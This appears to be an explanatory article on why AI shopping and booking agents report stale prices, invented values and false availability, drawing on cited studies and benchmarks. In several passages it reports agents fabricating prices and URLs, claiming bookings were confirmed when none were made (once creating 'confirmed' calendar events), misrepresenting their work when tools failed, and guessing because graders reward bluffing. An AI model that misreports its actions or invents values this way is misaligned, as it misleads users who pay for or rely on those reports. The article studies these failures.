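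Chen, Canini and colleagues reported in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (November 2026) how long stored copies of web pages last. They ran two web servers and put unguessable codes on each page, so that every answer showed which version of the page it came from. They asked a service about a page, changed the page, and asked again later. OpenAI's service began to give updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's could still give the old version after a day or more.

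Web servers can send a Cache-Control instruction with a page to limit how long others may reuse a copy. In a test of 19 Cache-Control settings, OpenAI and xAI ignored all of them. Anthropic also ignored them all until mid-October, when it began refetching some pages for every question if the site had forbidden storage. A shop that marks its prices as valid for one minute therefore can't count on agents to respect that limit.

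The three services also reused a copy of a page fetched for one customer to answer another. The ChatGPT and Claude consumer apps did the same across separate accounts, so starting a new chat doesn't guarantee a newer price. DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page again every time.

In about 60% of OpenAI's follow-up answers, the service fetched the updated page but still answered from the old one, so a request in the site's log doesn't prove that the agent used the new version. The researchers guess that the tool answers from its stored copy and saves the new one for the next question, but they couldn't see inside the tool to check. If they are right, asking the same question twice could give the old price first and the correct one second.

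For a test on public sites, the researchers chose eight web addresses that each return a number that only rises, such as the length of a blockchain. They asked each service for the current number every 45 minutes for about three days and compared the answers with their own log. Because the number never falls, the log shows when an old answer was last correct.

They also tested 90 ordinary homepages that change often. Each service first answered a question about the page, which could leave a copy in its cache. Twenty minutes later, the researchers asked it to quote the words after a fixed line, once at the normal address and once at an address with a random tag that forced a new fetch. If only the answer from the tagged address matched the researchers' own download, they labelled the normal answer stale. If only the answer from the normal address matched, they called the result a control miss.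 An old cached copy can't cause a control miss, so the rate of control misses shows how often answers fail to match for other reasons.

| Service | Typical delay on the rising numbers | Homepages labelled stale | Control misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Near zero | 17 | 13 |
| OpenAI | About 1 hour | 10 | 9 |
| xAI | About 8 hours | 12 | 4 |
| Anthropic | About 11 hours | 20 | 3 |

On the homepages, only Anthropic's stale answers clearly outnumbered its control misses. Anthropic is also the only service that reports when it fetched each page, so the researchers could check their labels against its fetch times. Of the answers they labelled stale, 76% really were, and the label caught 50% of all stale answers. Its accuracy for the other three services is unknown. The fetch times are better evidence than the label, and they show that 65% of Anthropic's answers at normal addresses came from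 copies more than an hour old, and 7% from copies more than a week old.

The delays in the table are medians, and some answers were much older. For one public number, Anthropic's tool mostly used a copy that was more than ten days old. Google's tool nearly always returned the current value when its fetch succeeded, but after a failed fetch it sometimes returned one more than a day old. The study is a snapshot, since these tools can change quickly and Anthropic's changed during the study.

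### How fast a copy goes out of date

The age of a copy matters more for some values than for others. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, give the standard way to calculate the risk that a copy is out of date. They assume that changes follow a Poisson process, which means that they occur at random and independently of one another, at an average rate r.

The chance that a value has not changed after time t is e^(−rt). To see where this comes from, divide t into n short intervals. The chance of a change in each is about rt/n, so the chance of no change in any of them is (1 − rt/n)^n, which approaches e^(−rt) as the intervals get shorter. The chance that a copy of age t is out of date is therefore:

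1 − e^(−rt)

If a price changes every 10 days on average, r is 0.1 per day. After one day, the chance that the copy is out of date is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. After seven days, it is 1 − e^(−0.7), or about 50%. The table lists this chance for copies of different ages, including 11 hours, Anthropic's typical delay in Chen and colleagues' test.

| Age of the copy | Value changes daily | Every 10 days | Every 100 days |
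|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4.1% | 0.4% | less than 0.1% |
| 11 hours | 37% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 day | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 7 days | 99.9% | 50% | 6.8% |

If the copies of all 20 laptop pages are one day old and each price changes every 10 days on average, the shopper should expect about two stale prices. If the prices change independently, the chance that all 20 are current is e^(−2), or about 14%.

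A cache that refreshes each page at a fixed interval I contains copies of every age between 0 and I. Averaging e^(−rt) over that interval gives the average freshness, the share of time for which the copy is up to date:

(1 − e^(−rI)) / (rI)

With a weekly refresh of the same price, rI is 0.7 and average freshness is about 72%. Refreshing every 10 days, as often as the price changes, lowers it to 63%. Reaching 80% would require a refresh about every 4.6 days. If refreshes come at random times but still average one a week, freshness falls from 72% to 1/(1 + rI), or 59%.

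Cho and Garcia-Molina also asked how a search engine should divide a limited number of visits between pages. In one example, five pages change one, two, three, four and five times a day, and the search engine can make five visits a day between them. It keeps the largest share of its copies up to date by never revisiting the page that changes five times a day, because each new copy would soon be out of date. This rule leaves the search engine with the oldest copies of the fastest-changing pages, where a shopper most needs a new one. Real search engines also consider how often people request a page, which could change the result.

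### Where the model fails

Cho and Garcia-Molina checked their assumption against daily copies of about 720,000 pages from 270 popular sites, taken over four months in 1999. Among pages that changed every 10 days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the predicted pattern. Daily visits couldn't show what happened within a day, and they warned that some pages may change at regular intervals. The model is still in use. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google, describes it as the most standard assumption in work on refreshing copies of web pages.

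Prices do not change independently during a sale. If a shop changes all 20 laptop prices at midnight on Black Friday, a copy saved the previous evening has 20 wrong prices, while on most other days it might have none. The average error rate over a year may be the same as if prices changed independently, but the errors occur together, so checking a few prices during a quiet week would give no warning of them.

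The formula is also inaccurate when data changes on a schedule, because it uses only the age of a copy. If a shop updates its prices every Monday at 6 a.m., a copy made that day at 7 a.m. is reliable for almost a week, while one made at 5 a.m. is out of date an hour later. The formula gives both copies the same risk at the same age.

The model can also overstate the risk. It counts a copy as out of date after any change, but a price that drops for a weekend sale often returns to its old level, so a copy from Friday may be correct again by Monday. The researchers also counted changes to whole pages, which can include a new advert or a corrected typo, so a page usually changes more often than the price on it.

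The hardest number to find is r, because a shopper rarely knows how often a price changes. The formula is most useful for deciding which values need a newer copy, with delivery dates and prices taking priority over battery life and screen size.

### Changes between reading and buying

A price can be correct when the agent reports it but change before the shopper pays, and stock can sell out in the same interval. The report was not stale under the definition above, but the shopper has the same problem.

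Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, separate these two situations. They record six times for each decision: when someone wrote the evidence, when the agent last verified it, when the agent decided, the last moment for changing the decision, when the user acts on it, and when the outcome is known. In one of their invented examples, a user asks at 13:05 for a restaurant for 20:30. At 18:40 the electricity company announces a power cut in the restaurant's district from 19:50. The choice was right at 13:05, and the agent could not have found the announcement then.

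If facts change at a constant rate r, the chance that the evidence still holds when the user acts is e^(−r × age of the evidence at the decision) × e^(−r × wait before acting). For the price that changes every 10 days, if the decision relies on a one-day-old copy and the user buys two days later, there is a 74% chance that the price is still correct. Even a copy taken at the moment of the decision would raise that only to 82%. The researchers call this limit the freshness ceiling. They note that real facts change in bursts, so the exact percentages depend on the same weak assumption of a constant rate as Cho and Garcia-Molina's formulas.

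If something changes during the wait, only later information can reveal it. The study tested how models use such information with synthetic decisions and news. In the hardest test, the models changed their choice at least 90.6% of the time when they received news that required it. The weaker models also reacted to news that should have made no difference. In a version where no decision needed to change, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept all its choices, Qwen3-235B kept 40.6% and Ministral 8B kept 18.8%. The two weaker models abandoned every choice where the disruption had ended before the activity began. A shopping agent with this weakness might abandon its choice of laptop because of a delivery strike that ended last week.

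Most web agents stop once they deliver their report, so they miss any later changes, and the shopper has to check the price again before paying. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) includes a test of agents that buy things themselves, in which the shop raises an item's price to 1.2 times the original. The agents are instructed to stop if the total looks abnormal or inconsistent, but this works only if they still have the earlier price to compare with.

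### When the answer key is out of date

Benchmarks on live websites compare an agent's answers with reference answers collected earlier. Those reference answers can also go stale, so an agent's correct answer may not match them.

*WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that came second in a competition based on WebRetriever, a benchmark of questions about live sites. Han examined the agent's results on 100 public practice tasks and found 13 in which the reference answer no longer matched the live site or used a different definition. In one kind of mismatch, the reference used the 100-year global warming potential of a gas and the site used the 20-year figure, or the reverse. Those figures have different header paths, and both may be current. Han doesn't give separate counts for the two problems, so the number of stale references may be well below 13. He was also judging his own agent's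 failures, which gives him a reason to blame the answer key, although anyone with the task and a saved page could check his judgments.

Hu and colleagues found the same problem in their three benchmarks. They checked cases in which faulty annotations had caused answers to be marked wrong. In 76% of these cases, the correct answer had changed since the reference answer was written. In another 10%, the cited pages no longer supported the reference answer.

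An outdated answer key can cause stale answers to be marked correct, as well as current ones to be marked wrong. If the key still lists laptop 7 at €1,049, an agent that reads an old cached copy gets the point and one that reads the live page loses it. An unchanged agent's score can also fall from one month to the next. Han suggests saving a timestamped screenshot with each reference answer. The screenshot would let a reviewer see whether the site had changed or the agent had made a mistake, though it wouldn't keep the answer current.

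Some questions don't have this problem because they specify a date. For example, the price of laptop 7 on 1 October doesn't change later, although a record of that price may become harder to find.

### Checks for stale values

Every value in the report should have its own capture time, for example "€1,049, page captured 2 December, 14:10". One date at the top of the table isn't enough, because the agent may have read a new copy of one page and a week-old copy of another. The time has to come from the tool's record, because if the model uses the current date instead, an old copy will look new. Anthropic's fetch tool returns a field called `retrieved_at` with each page. Chen and colleagues found no equivalent for OpenAI or xAI, and none of the services they studied shows the time to ordinary users.

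If the capture time is missing or too old, the agent can force a live reload. Anthropic lets developers do this by setting `use_cache` to false. The agent can also add a random parameter to the end of the URL, such as `?check=48213`, which made OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI fetch the page again in Chen and colleagues' tests. The parameter's name matters because Anthropic's tool ignores some common tracking parameters, such as `utm_source`, and would reuse its old copy. A reload also can't help if the shop sends an old copy from its own cache.

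A check that reads the same cache as the agent will confirm the stale value. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a system for grading agents' research reports, verifies claims against stored page text and fetches a page again only if the stored copy looks abnormal. This keeps the grades consistent and works for checking whether the agent read its source correctly, but it can't show whether a price is still current.

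Reloading all 20 pages in a live browser takes several minutes. The shopper can save most of that time by waiting until just before buying, reloading only the pages for the two or three laptops they are still considering, and checking only the values that change often.

A date on a page can show that its owner has neglected it. The most useful dates refer to the value, such as "offer ends 30 November" or "prices valid from 1 December". If the agent reports the offer price on 2 December, the shopper can see the problem without reloading the page. A general "last updated" date is weaker because the owner may have changed something else, and Hu and colleagues' experiment with swapped dates shows how easily a false one can mislead a model. Sites' automatic notices of changes are also unreliable. In one large set of pages, Busa-Fekete and colleagues found that fewer than one in five notices came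 with a real change, and more than half of the real changes had no notice.

Many product pages have no date. For these, the shopper can put the laptop in the basket and compare the total with the price the agent reported. The total can still change before payment, but it is usually closer to what the shop will charge than the price on any copy of the product page.

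## Values the agent never saw on a page

An unsupported value is one that did not appear in anything the agent read, such as the "11 hours" of battery life for laptop 14. The model generated that figure, probably from what it learned in training about similar laptops.

Searching the agent's observations for a reported value separates unsupported values from stale and misread ones, which do appear there. The search should exclude the model's own reasoning, which the trajectory can also include. If the model guesses "about 11 hours" at step 4 and copies that into its report at step 40, a search of the whole trajectory will find the guess.

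A match also has to refer to the right product. "30 days" may appear on the pages of six shops, but none of them supports a 30-day return window for laptop 12, whose own page has only a link labelled "Returns". In tools like Claude Code's, a small model reads the page and answers the main model's question. The small model could invent a figure, so the search has to cover the text of the page rather than the small model's answer.

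Some values appear on no page but follow from what the agent read. For example, a price of €1,049 and a delivery charge of €20 support a total of €1,069. Such totals should be checked separately. CostBench's *How Accurately Does a Search-Grounded AI Model Quote Software Pricing?* describes a test of a model with web search on 110 software products. The model's monthly price matched CostBench's records for 81% of the products, but its cost for a team of 25 matched for only 34%, and the most common failure was an invented team total. Some mismatches were due to errors in CostBench's own records, but probably too few to explain the gap.

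### Unsupported but correct

If the 30-day return window turned out to be right, as it might, some researchers would not count it as an error of this kind. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's hallucination as an action that is unfaithful to its instructions, its history or what it observes, and classes hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong ones. That works well for an agent that clicks a nonexistent button. In another of the paper's examples, a colleague asks an agent an unexpected question and it answers "1-2 weeks", although nothing it had read contained an estimate. The classification works less well there, because the job might really take two weeks.

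A value the agent never saw on a page is better called unsupported, even if it is correct. The agent would have written "30 days" even if the shop allowed only 14, so its answer is no evidence about this shop. The main objection, that models remember many facts and a correct value does the shopper no harm, is fair for a laptop's screen size, which doesn't change after launch, but weak for prices. Tripathi (2026), in *Your AI agent is guessing prices. Here's the fix*, asked GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 for the prices of 15 products without any tools. Each model matched the live price exactly for two of them. For a Kindle Paperwhite, a model can give the launch price of $159.99 from memory, but the live price was $199.99.

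An agent can include values it never saw on a page if it labels them "from memory, not checked". A shopper can then accept a product's screen size, for example, and look up its price.

### Prices for companies that publish none

Agents often report unsupported values when they can't find a number they were asked for. The site may block the agent, the page may load only partially, or the company may not publish a price. The model may then supply a number from memory, take one from a third-party site, or find one for a different company with the same name.

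All three values look the same in the shopper's table, but only the number from memory is unsupported in the strict sense. The other two are in the trajectory, so a search will find them. However, the agent read only that a review site gives €1,049, which doesn't support the claim that the shop charges €1,049.

BeSeenByAI, a company that sells services to make websites more visible to AI systems, tested how often assistants state a price when a website doesn't show one. According to The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026), the company picked 136 websites that showed no price anywhere and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, all with web search on, how much each brand costs. About 78.5% of the answers stated a price, compared with 96.7% for a control group of 50 pages that did show one.

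The study doesn't show how many of those prices were wrong. Where the researchers could compare the assistants' answers, 39.2% of sites got different prices from different assistants. They checked all 38 of these cases by hand:

| What the hand check found | Cases |
|---|---|
| Different plans or billing periods | 17 |
| A wrong number for the right company | 10 |
| A different business with the same name | 6 |
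| Effectively the same price | 4 |
| An error in the researchers' own data | 1 |

Of the 38 disagreements, 16 involved a clearly wrong price. The 17 cases with different plans or billing periods are closer to misread tables, because each number could be correct under its own heading. The check would have missed any site where all the assistants gave the same wrong price, which could easily happen if they all relied on one outdated review. The researchers ran the test only once, and the company benefits if brands worry about the result.

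About a third of the answers for the 136 sites didn't cite the brand's own domain. Review and comparison sites such as G2 and Capterra made up roughly a quarter of the outside citations.

A link to the vendor's own site doesn't prove that a quoted price appears there. AIBuilder Marketplace's *Who do AI engines cite for software pricing?* (2026) counted the citations in 20 ChatGPT answers about business software and found that 62 of 73 pointed to the vendor's site. Its *8 of 17 AI answers quoted a price we could not find* (2026) compared the amounts in those answers with copies of the vendors' pricing pages from the same morning. Three answers had no usable copy to compare with, and eight of the other 17 included at least one amount that wasn't on the page. The missing amounts weren't necessarily wrong, since they could have come from another page or region, or from converting a yearly price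 to a monthly one. Seventeen answers is also a very small sample.

Tripathi saw the same problem with retail products. The two models gave more exact prices with built-in web search than from memory, but every run still contained wrong prices, each with a link to a source.

### What an agent does when it can't read the price

David Kaufman, the founder of Siteline, had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 look up 100 business software products and list the monthly price and main features of every public plan. Siteline sells tools for tracking how agents use websites. PPC Land reports that 30% of the 534 runs hit at least one access error. Those runs took 58% of their content from third-party sources, compared with 12% for runs without an error. In 5% of all runs, the agent used nothing from the vendor's site.

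Zendesk's pricing page loaded, but its table of plans needed JavaScript, which the agent's fetch tool didn't run. The agent tried a plan comparison page, which also failed, and then relied on two outside blogs. For Braze, a marketing platform, the agent could not open the pricing pages in any run. It used an article on Braze's own site that took its figures from G2 and Vendr, so even a citation to braze.com would have led to third-party prices.

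With Iterable, another marketing platform, the agent tried to open iterable.com/pricing. That address was not in its search results and doesn't exist, so the agent had made it up. A request to an invented address fails, which soon reveals the error, but nothing similar happens when an agent invents a price.

Search Engine Journal's *AI Agents Are Failing To Read B2B Pricing, Study Warns* notes that the test covered one model and one task, and that Siteline has a commercial interest in the result. The test also measured where the agent's content came from, not whether its prices were right.

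Kaufman later worked with the marketing writer Kevin Indig on a broader test, in which they asked three questions about each of 100 products and ran each question five times. Indig (2026) reports in *Where AI agents get stuck on your site* that when a vendor published no real price, 45% of the runs cited at least one third-party source. The other 55% cited only the vendor's own pages, usually with an explanation that the price was available only from the sales team or that the vendor hadn't published one.

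That is much better behaviour than BeSeenByAI found, perhaps partly because the requests were worded differently. "How much does it cost?" implies that a price exists, while an agent asked to find a product's pricing can answer "none published". The two studies also used different systems and measured different things, since an agent can cite a review site without stating a price.

In the pricing runs, agents fell back on third-party sources in 77% of runs with an access error and 17% of runs without one. Access errors may not explain the whole gap, because companies that block agents may also be more likely to hide their prices. But even when the vendor showed a price, 18% of runs cited a third party.

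### The "wrong 86% of the time" headline

The most widely reported figure on shopping errors in 2026 comes from Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims. Cawley (2026), in *Study*, covered its research under the headline "AI Shopping Assistants Are Wrong 86% of the Time", but the article also describes the 86% as the share that "produced a factual conflict", which is a different measure.

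The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) reports that Product.ai asked the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 220 shopping questions, five times each, and collected 8,794 responses. For 86% of the questions, the responses contained a repeatable conflict over a checkable detail. If seven services give a laptop's weight as 1.4 kg and one gives 1.6 kg, the question counts as a conflict even though seven of the eight may be right.

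A conflict on 86% of questions is compatible with a low rate of wrong answers. If each of the eight services gave five checkable details per question, and each detail had an independent 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all 40 were correct would be 0.95^40, or about 13%. About 87% of questions would then produce a conflict, although only 5% of the details would be wrong. This is not an estimate of the assistants' true error rate, because real errors aren't independent and Product.ai counted only conflicts that it could repeat.

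Of 913 price answers that Product.ai could check, 85% matched the current listed price. At that rate, about three of the shopper's 20 laptop prices would be wrong. The wrong prices were off by a median of $300, and almost none were only slightly off. Errors that large seem more likely to come from a different configuration or model than from small price changes. The 15% that didn't match probably includes misread and stale values as well as unsupported ones, so it is not a rate for unsupported values alone.

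The share of what Product.ai calls costly errors also varied widely between services, from 14% for the paid version of Perplexity to 56% for the free version of Gemini. Claude's share was 44% in the free version and 21% in the paid one.

### Tests with broken browsing tools

Developers can test more directly whether an agent makes up information by breaking its tools on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which the model needed a tool, such as a web browser, that OpenAI had disabled or made return error codes. Earlier models tended to make up information in this situation. OpenAI measured the share of responses that misrepresented what the model had done or found. When the browsing tool was broken, the share was 61% for o3, an older model, and 11% for GPT-5's reasoning version. In a similar test with questions about missing images, the shares were 87% and 9%.

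The improvement came at least partly from training on the same kind of problem. OpenAI gave the model tasks it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting that. This is good evidence that training can reduce fabrication when a tool visibly fails. It is weaker evidence about pages that return a success code but no price, because the agent sees no sign of failure. Both models are also more than a year old.

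OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a different check. OpenAI took real conversations with the previous model, had the new model regenerate the last reply, and used automatic labels to look for deceptive behaviour. This estimates how common the problem would be in ordinary use, where most tools work. The company uses it mainly to check that a new model isn't much worse than the last, so it doesn't replace a test in which every browser is broken.

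### How readily models guess

Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess when they don't know a fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, which reports how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it didn't answer correctly. In October 2026, the firm reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*). In November 2026, it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*).

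These rates measure recall of facts, not web reading. OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, help show the difference. The table gives the results without web access, in percent. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 | 89 |
| o3 | 54 | 46 | 0 | 100 |
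| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 33 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 99 |

o3's share of wrong answers fell from 46% to 4.6% when it could browse, according to OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent. It answered the rest correctly and never declined, so its guessing rate was still 100%. A shopper whose agent can open the right pages may therefore see few errors even from a model that always guesses. The guessing rate matters most for cells the agent couldn't fill from a page. Even there it is only a rough guide, because a model may behave differently after a failed search than in a quiz.

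### Allowing "not found"

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent that "not found" is an acceptable answer. The agent will then leave some cells blank that it could have filled correctly.

Suppose a correct value is worth 1 to the shopper, a blank is worth 0, and a wrong value costs c. If the agent's value has a probability p of being correct, reporting it is worth p − c(1 − p) on average. That is better than a blank only if:

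p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong return window does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent should report it only when it is at least 90% sure. If wrong values do no harm, it should always guess. A test that counts only correct answers does not penalize wrong ones, so a model trained against it learns to guess. OpenAI's GPT-5 card similarly attributes overconfidence to the high reward a model earns when the grader fails to catch a bluff.

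The results for the two small models in the table suggest that declining to answer when unsure can prevent many wrong answers while losing few correct ones. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 thinking mini gave two fewer correct answers than o4-mini and 49 fewer wrong ones. They are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of declining to answer. Neither had web access. An agent with web access can keep looking, but permission to write "not found" may lead it to stop after the first page fails. It is not yet known how many needless blanks this causes on real shopping tasks.

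A blank is at least easy to see. The shopper can look up three missing prices in a few minutes, but finding three invented ones means checking all 20. The agent can also make blanks more useful by giving the reason:

- "not stated", if the page loaded in full and had no such value
- "page blocked" or "page incomplete", if the agent couldn't read it
- "€1,049 on a comparison site, not confirmed by the shop", if only an outside source had a price

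These labels depend on the agent's honesty and on whether it noticed the problem. It may write "not stated" when the page was incomplete, and the shopper would wrongly conclude that the shop doesn't publish the value.

In Tripathi's design, ordinary program code inserts each price from freshly fetched data, along with its source and time, and blocks any price that the model types itself. If the fetch fails, the code receives a clear failure status instead of a number. Tripathi wrote the guide for Apify, which sells the scraping tool that the design uses, but the principle works with any reliable source of structured data. The design prevents the model from making up a price, though the code can still insert the price of the wrong product. It is also harder to apply to details that a shop explains in paragraphs of small print, such as the return window.

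## False claims that something is or is not available

An availability claim is a statement that someone can or cannot buy, book or find something. An agent might send a shopper to a laptop that the shop can't deliver, or report that a laptop is unavailable when the shopper could have bought it. The second error is harder to notice, because people rarely try to buy something that an agent has ruled out.

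Both errors concern one named item, such as laptop 7 or a room at a particular hotel. A list with missing rows is a separate problem.

### What "in stock" leaves out

A complete availability claim gives the variant, the quantity, the buyer, the place and the time. For example: "At 14:10 on 2 December, the shop would sell one laptop 7 with 32 GB to a private customer and deliver it to an address in Vienna." The shopper can test that claim by trying to place the order. "Laptop 7 is in stock" is harder to test, because each missing term can change the answer:

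| Missing term | How "in stock" can mislead |
|---|---|
| Variant | The shop has the 16 GB version but not the 32 GB one |
| Quantity | The shop has one left and the shopper needs three |
| Buyer | The offer is only for students or business customers |
| Place | The shop delivers to Germany but not to Austria |
| Time | The shop has the laptop but can't deliver it before Christmas |

Without these terms, labels such as "in stock" and "pre-order" are often neither true nor false. A laptop that ships in March is available to someone who can wait, but not to someone who needs a present next week.

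*Get In, Decide, Prove* applies a similar standard to merchants' sites. A page passes its availability check if it shows whether the chosen configuration is in stock or bookable under the chosen circumstances. A clear "sold out" passes too, because it settles the question. The study separates two kinds of doubt that a stock column with only "yes" and "no" can't record. A term is indeterminate if the agent read the page but the page doesn't settle the matter, and unknown if the agent couldn't see the evidence.

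### How false "available" claims arise

Many shops put a second copy of their product data in the page code, where search engines can read it but visitors don't see it. For laptop 7, it might look like this:

```
"offers": {
  "price": "1049.00",
  "priceCurrency": "EUR",
  "availability": "https://schema.org/InStock"
}
```

A product page's code may include a copy of the stock status for programs to read, written in a shared vocabulary such as Schema.org. If one program writes this copy and another writes the visible page, the code may still contain `InStock` after the button has changed to "Sold out". The copy may also have a single stock value for all versions of a laptop. An agent that reads the code can then report a status that no visitor would see.

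*Get In, Decide, Prove* found errors that suggest shops don't always check this data. Of the four merchants it examined closely, two used type names that don't exist in the vocabulary, and one had published unfilled template text as a product name. None of these errors concerned stock, and four merchants are too few to estimate an error rate.

Correct data of this kind can help agents. Elnaffar and Rashidi tested agents on two versions of one shop. The agents met all the requirements in 134 of 150 runs on the improved version, whose buttons also carried stock and availability values, and in 74 of 150 runs on the ordinary version.

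The first of the five tasks is the most relevant because agents sometimes misjudged stock, though they also chose wrong products and had trouble with the basket. They passed it in 29 of 30 runs on the improved version and 22 of 30 on the ordinary one. The researchers didn't count stock errors separately, but if every stock error made a run fail, at most eight runs on the ordinary version had one. The researchers used one prototype shop and models that are now old, and they didn't test what agents do when two copies of the data disagree.

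A default location can produce a false "available" even if all the data on the page agree. *Get In, Decide, Prove* assessed 330 online stores on an order for delivery to New York, using a connection from Ontario. With the simpler of the study's two programs, 30 stores served prices in Canadian dollars or pounds. A stock label on such a page may also apply to another country. An agent running on a server abroad can have this problem even when the shopper is at home.

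Product pages also tend to open with one version already selected, and the stock label applies to that version. If the page for laptop 7 opens on 16 GB, an agent checking the 32 GB version will report the 16 GB version's stock label unless it selects 32 GB first.

Marketplaces add another copy of the data, because they list other companies' products. Amazon's Buy for Me, for example, uses AI to order products from other companies' sites for Amazon customers. Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026) reports that Angie Chua, who runs a stationery brand in California and had not joined the program, received at least several orders for products that were out of stock or that she had deleted from her site. She cancelled several of them and refunded the customers.

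According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amazon uses AI systems to check that these listings are in stock, and the service covered more than 500,000 products. The news reports show that an agent can accept an order for something the seller no longer has. They don't give an error rate, and even a good check could let through a few bad orders in a catalogue of that size.

Another seller, the artist Sammy Gorin, told Modern Retail that she had used Buy for Me to buy a product from the wholesale section of her own site, which is password-protected and only for approved retailers. The product was available in the sense that the order went through, but she had not offered it to ordinary customers on those terms.

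Booking calendars can mislead in the same way. A hotel's calendar may show Friday as open although the hotel requires a two-night stay at weekends. Or the only free room may sleep two when a family of four needs a room. Some sites check the dates, length of stay and number of guests together only when someone tries to book. Someone else may also take the last room after the calendar loads, making the agent's claim stale.

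### The availability step in a test of shopping assistants

The most direct measurement is in Smarter Sorting's *How We Tested 5 AI Shopping Assistants Across 2,500 Interactions* (2026). The company tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Claude and Copilot in five steps for each of 100 products: giving general advice, naming the exact product and variant, listing its ingredients, checking availability, and trying to complete the purchase or show how to do so. For the availability step, the company asked whether the user could buy the product in the US and have it delivered by a certain date, and requested the retailer, stock status, price and shipping estimate.

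This step failed 52.7% of the time, but the question asked for several things at once. The company doesn't separate a wrong stock status from, say, a bad shipping estimate, so the share of false stock claims is unknown. The company lists prices and shipping details among its reference data, but not stock levels, so it is unclear how it judged the stock claims.

Later steps also depended on earlier ones, so an assistant that chose the wrong variant at step two would probably check the availability of the wrong product at step four. Confusing variants was the most common error in the test, with 234 cases.

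By a stricter standard, 71.8% of all 2,500 answers fell short, so availability wasn't necessarily the weakest step. Smarter Sorting sells product classification and has an interest in showing that assistants need better product data. The test also dates from January 2026 and used models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, that newer ones have since replaced. ChatGPT then had Instant Checkout, a feature for buying within the chat. OpenAI later moved away from it, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*. The result is a good reason to check an assistant's availability claims, but 52.7% is not an error rate for stock claims by today's agents.

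### Bookings that may not exist

An agent that makes a booking can also be wrong about whether it succeeded. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) includes a simulated trip in which the first attempt to book the outward journey returns "submitted", with a note that the operator has received the request but has not confirmed the result. The test has two versions with the same message, but the ticket exists in only one of them. An agent that books again without checking may buy two tickets, while one that treats "submitted" as success may have none. The agent has to open the list of bookings to find out whether the ticket exists.

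Agents sometimes report that a booking is complete without checking that it was made. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent told the user it could see a page of reservation details, although it had not captured the page. It then created two Google Calendar events with flight numbers and the status "confirmed", and reported that the booking was complete. The events make the report more convincing because a traveller may take them for separate evidence. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a simulated airline agent that confirmed a $771 booking to a customer but never made it. These two cases don't show how common the error is.

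Booking by phone can produce a subtler error. Google's Gemini can call US businesses to reserve a table, following instructions that the user approves before the call. According to GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026), it ends the call and reports back if a request falls outside those instructions. If the user asked for 7:00 and the restaurant could offer only 7:30, Gemini could correctly report that there was no table at 7:00, but not that there was no table that night. It would also be wrong to report a place on the waiting list as a reservation. Users can check what the restaurant agreed to by reading a transcript of the call. Google's account of the system gives no success rate for bookings at noisy restaurants.

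### How false "unavailable" claims arise

An agent that couldn't read a shop's page may report that the shop doesn't have a laptop. *Get In, Decide, Prove* tested whether two programs that openly identified themselves as automated could read 555 merchants' home pages. Neither program could read the page at 18.9% of the sites. The share was 29.2% for retailers and 42.9% for travel sites, of which there were only 35. In a closer study of four merchants, three blocked both programs from the pages with their offers. An AI assistant operating an ordinary browser, with a person approving each step, opened those pages at all three.

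A blocked agent can report the block instead of making a false claim. *Back to Basics* (2026) reports results for an agent on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on 15 live websites. One site showed the agent a bot check, and the agent mentioned it in its final answer in 93% of 86 runs. On each of the other sites, it mentioned a bot check in at most 2.4% of runs. This is encouraging, but the tasks were not specifically about availability, and the check was easy to recognise.

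A half-loaded page gives no such signal. If the script for the "Add to basket" button hasn't run, the agent may take the missing button to mean that laptop 7 has sold out.

Searches can hide products too. Some search boxes return only exact matches, so a search for "32GB" may find nothing if the shop writes "32 GB" with a space. Filters can also stay on from an earlier search. If the agent filtered for laptops under €1,000 and then searches for laptop 7 with that filter still on, the 32 GB version at €1,049 won't appear.

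Booking sites have many fields that an agent can get wrong, such as dates, guests and room type. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) measures how many of a task's conditions an agent meets. On Booking.com, one system met 89.2% of the conditions but met all of them in only half of the tasks. Agents did better with locations, which they often filled in early. The test included commercial agents from 2024 and 2025, and it measured task completion, not false claims. But if an agent enters even one wrong date, a report of "no rooms" doesn't apply to the trip the user asked about.

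A checkout form may also reject the shopper's address, perhaps because the flat number is in the wrong field or the shop doesn't deliver to parcel lockers. The agent may then report that the laptop is "not available", although the shop would deliver it to the shopper's office.

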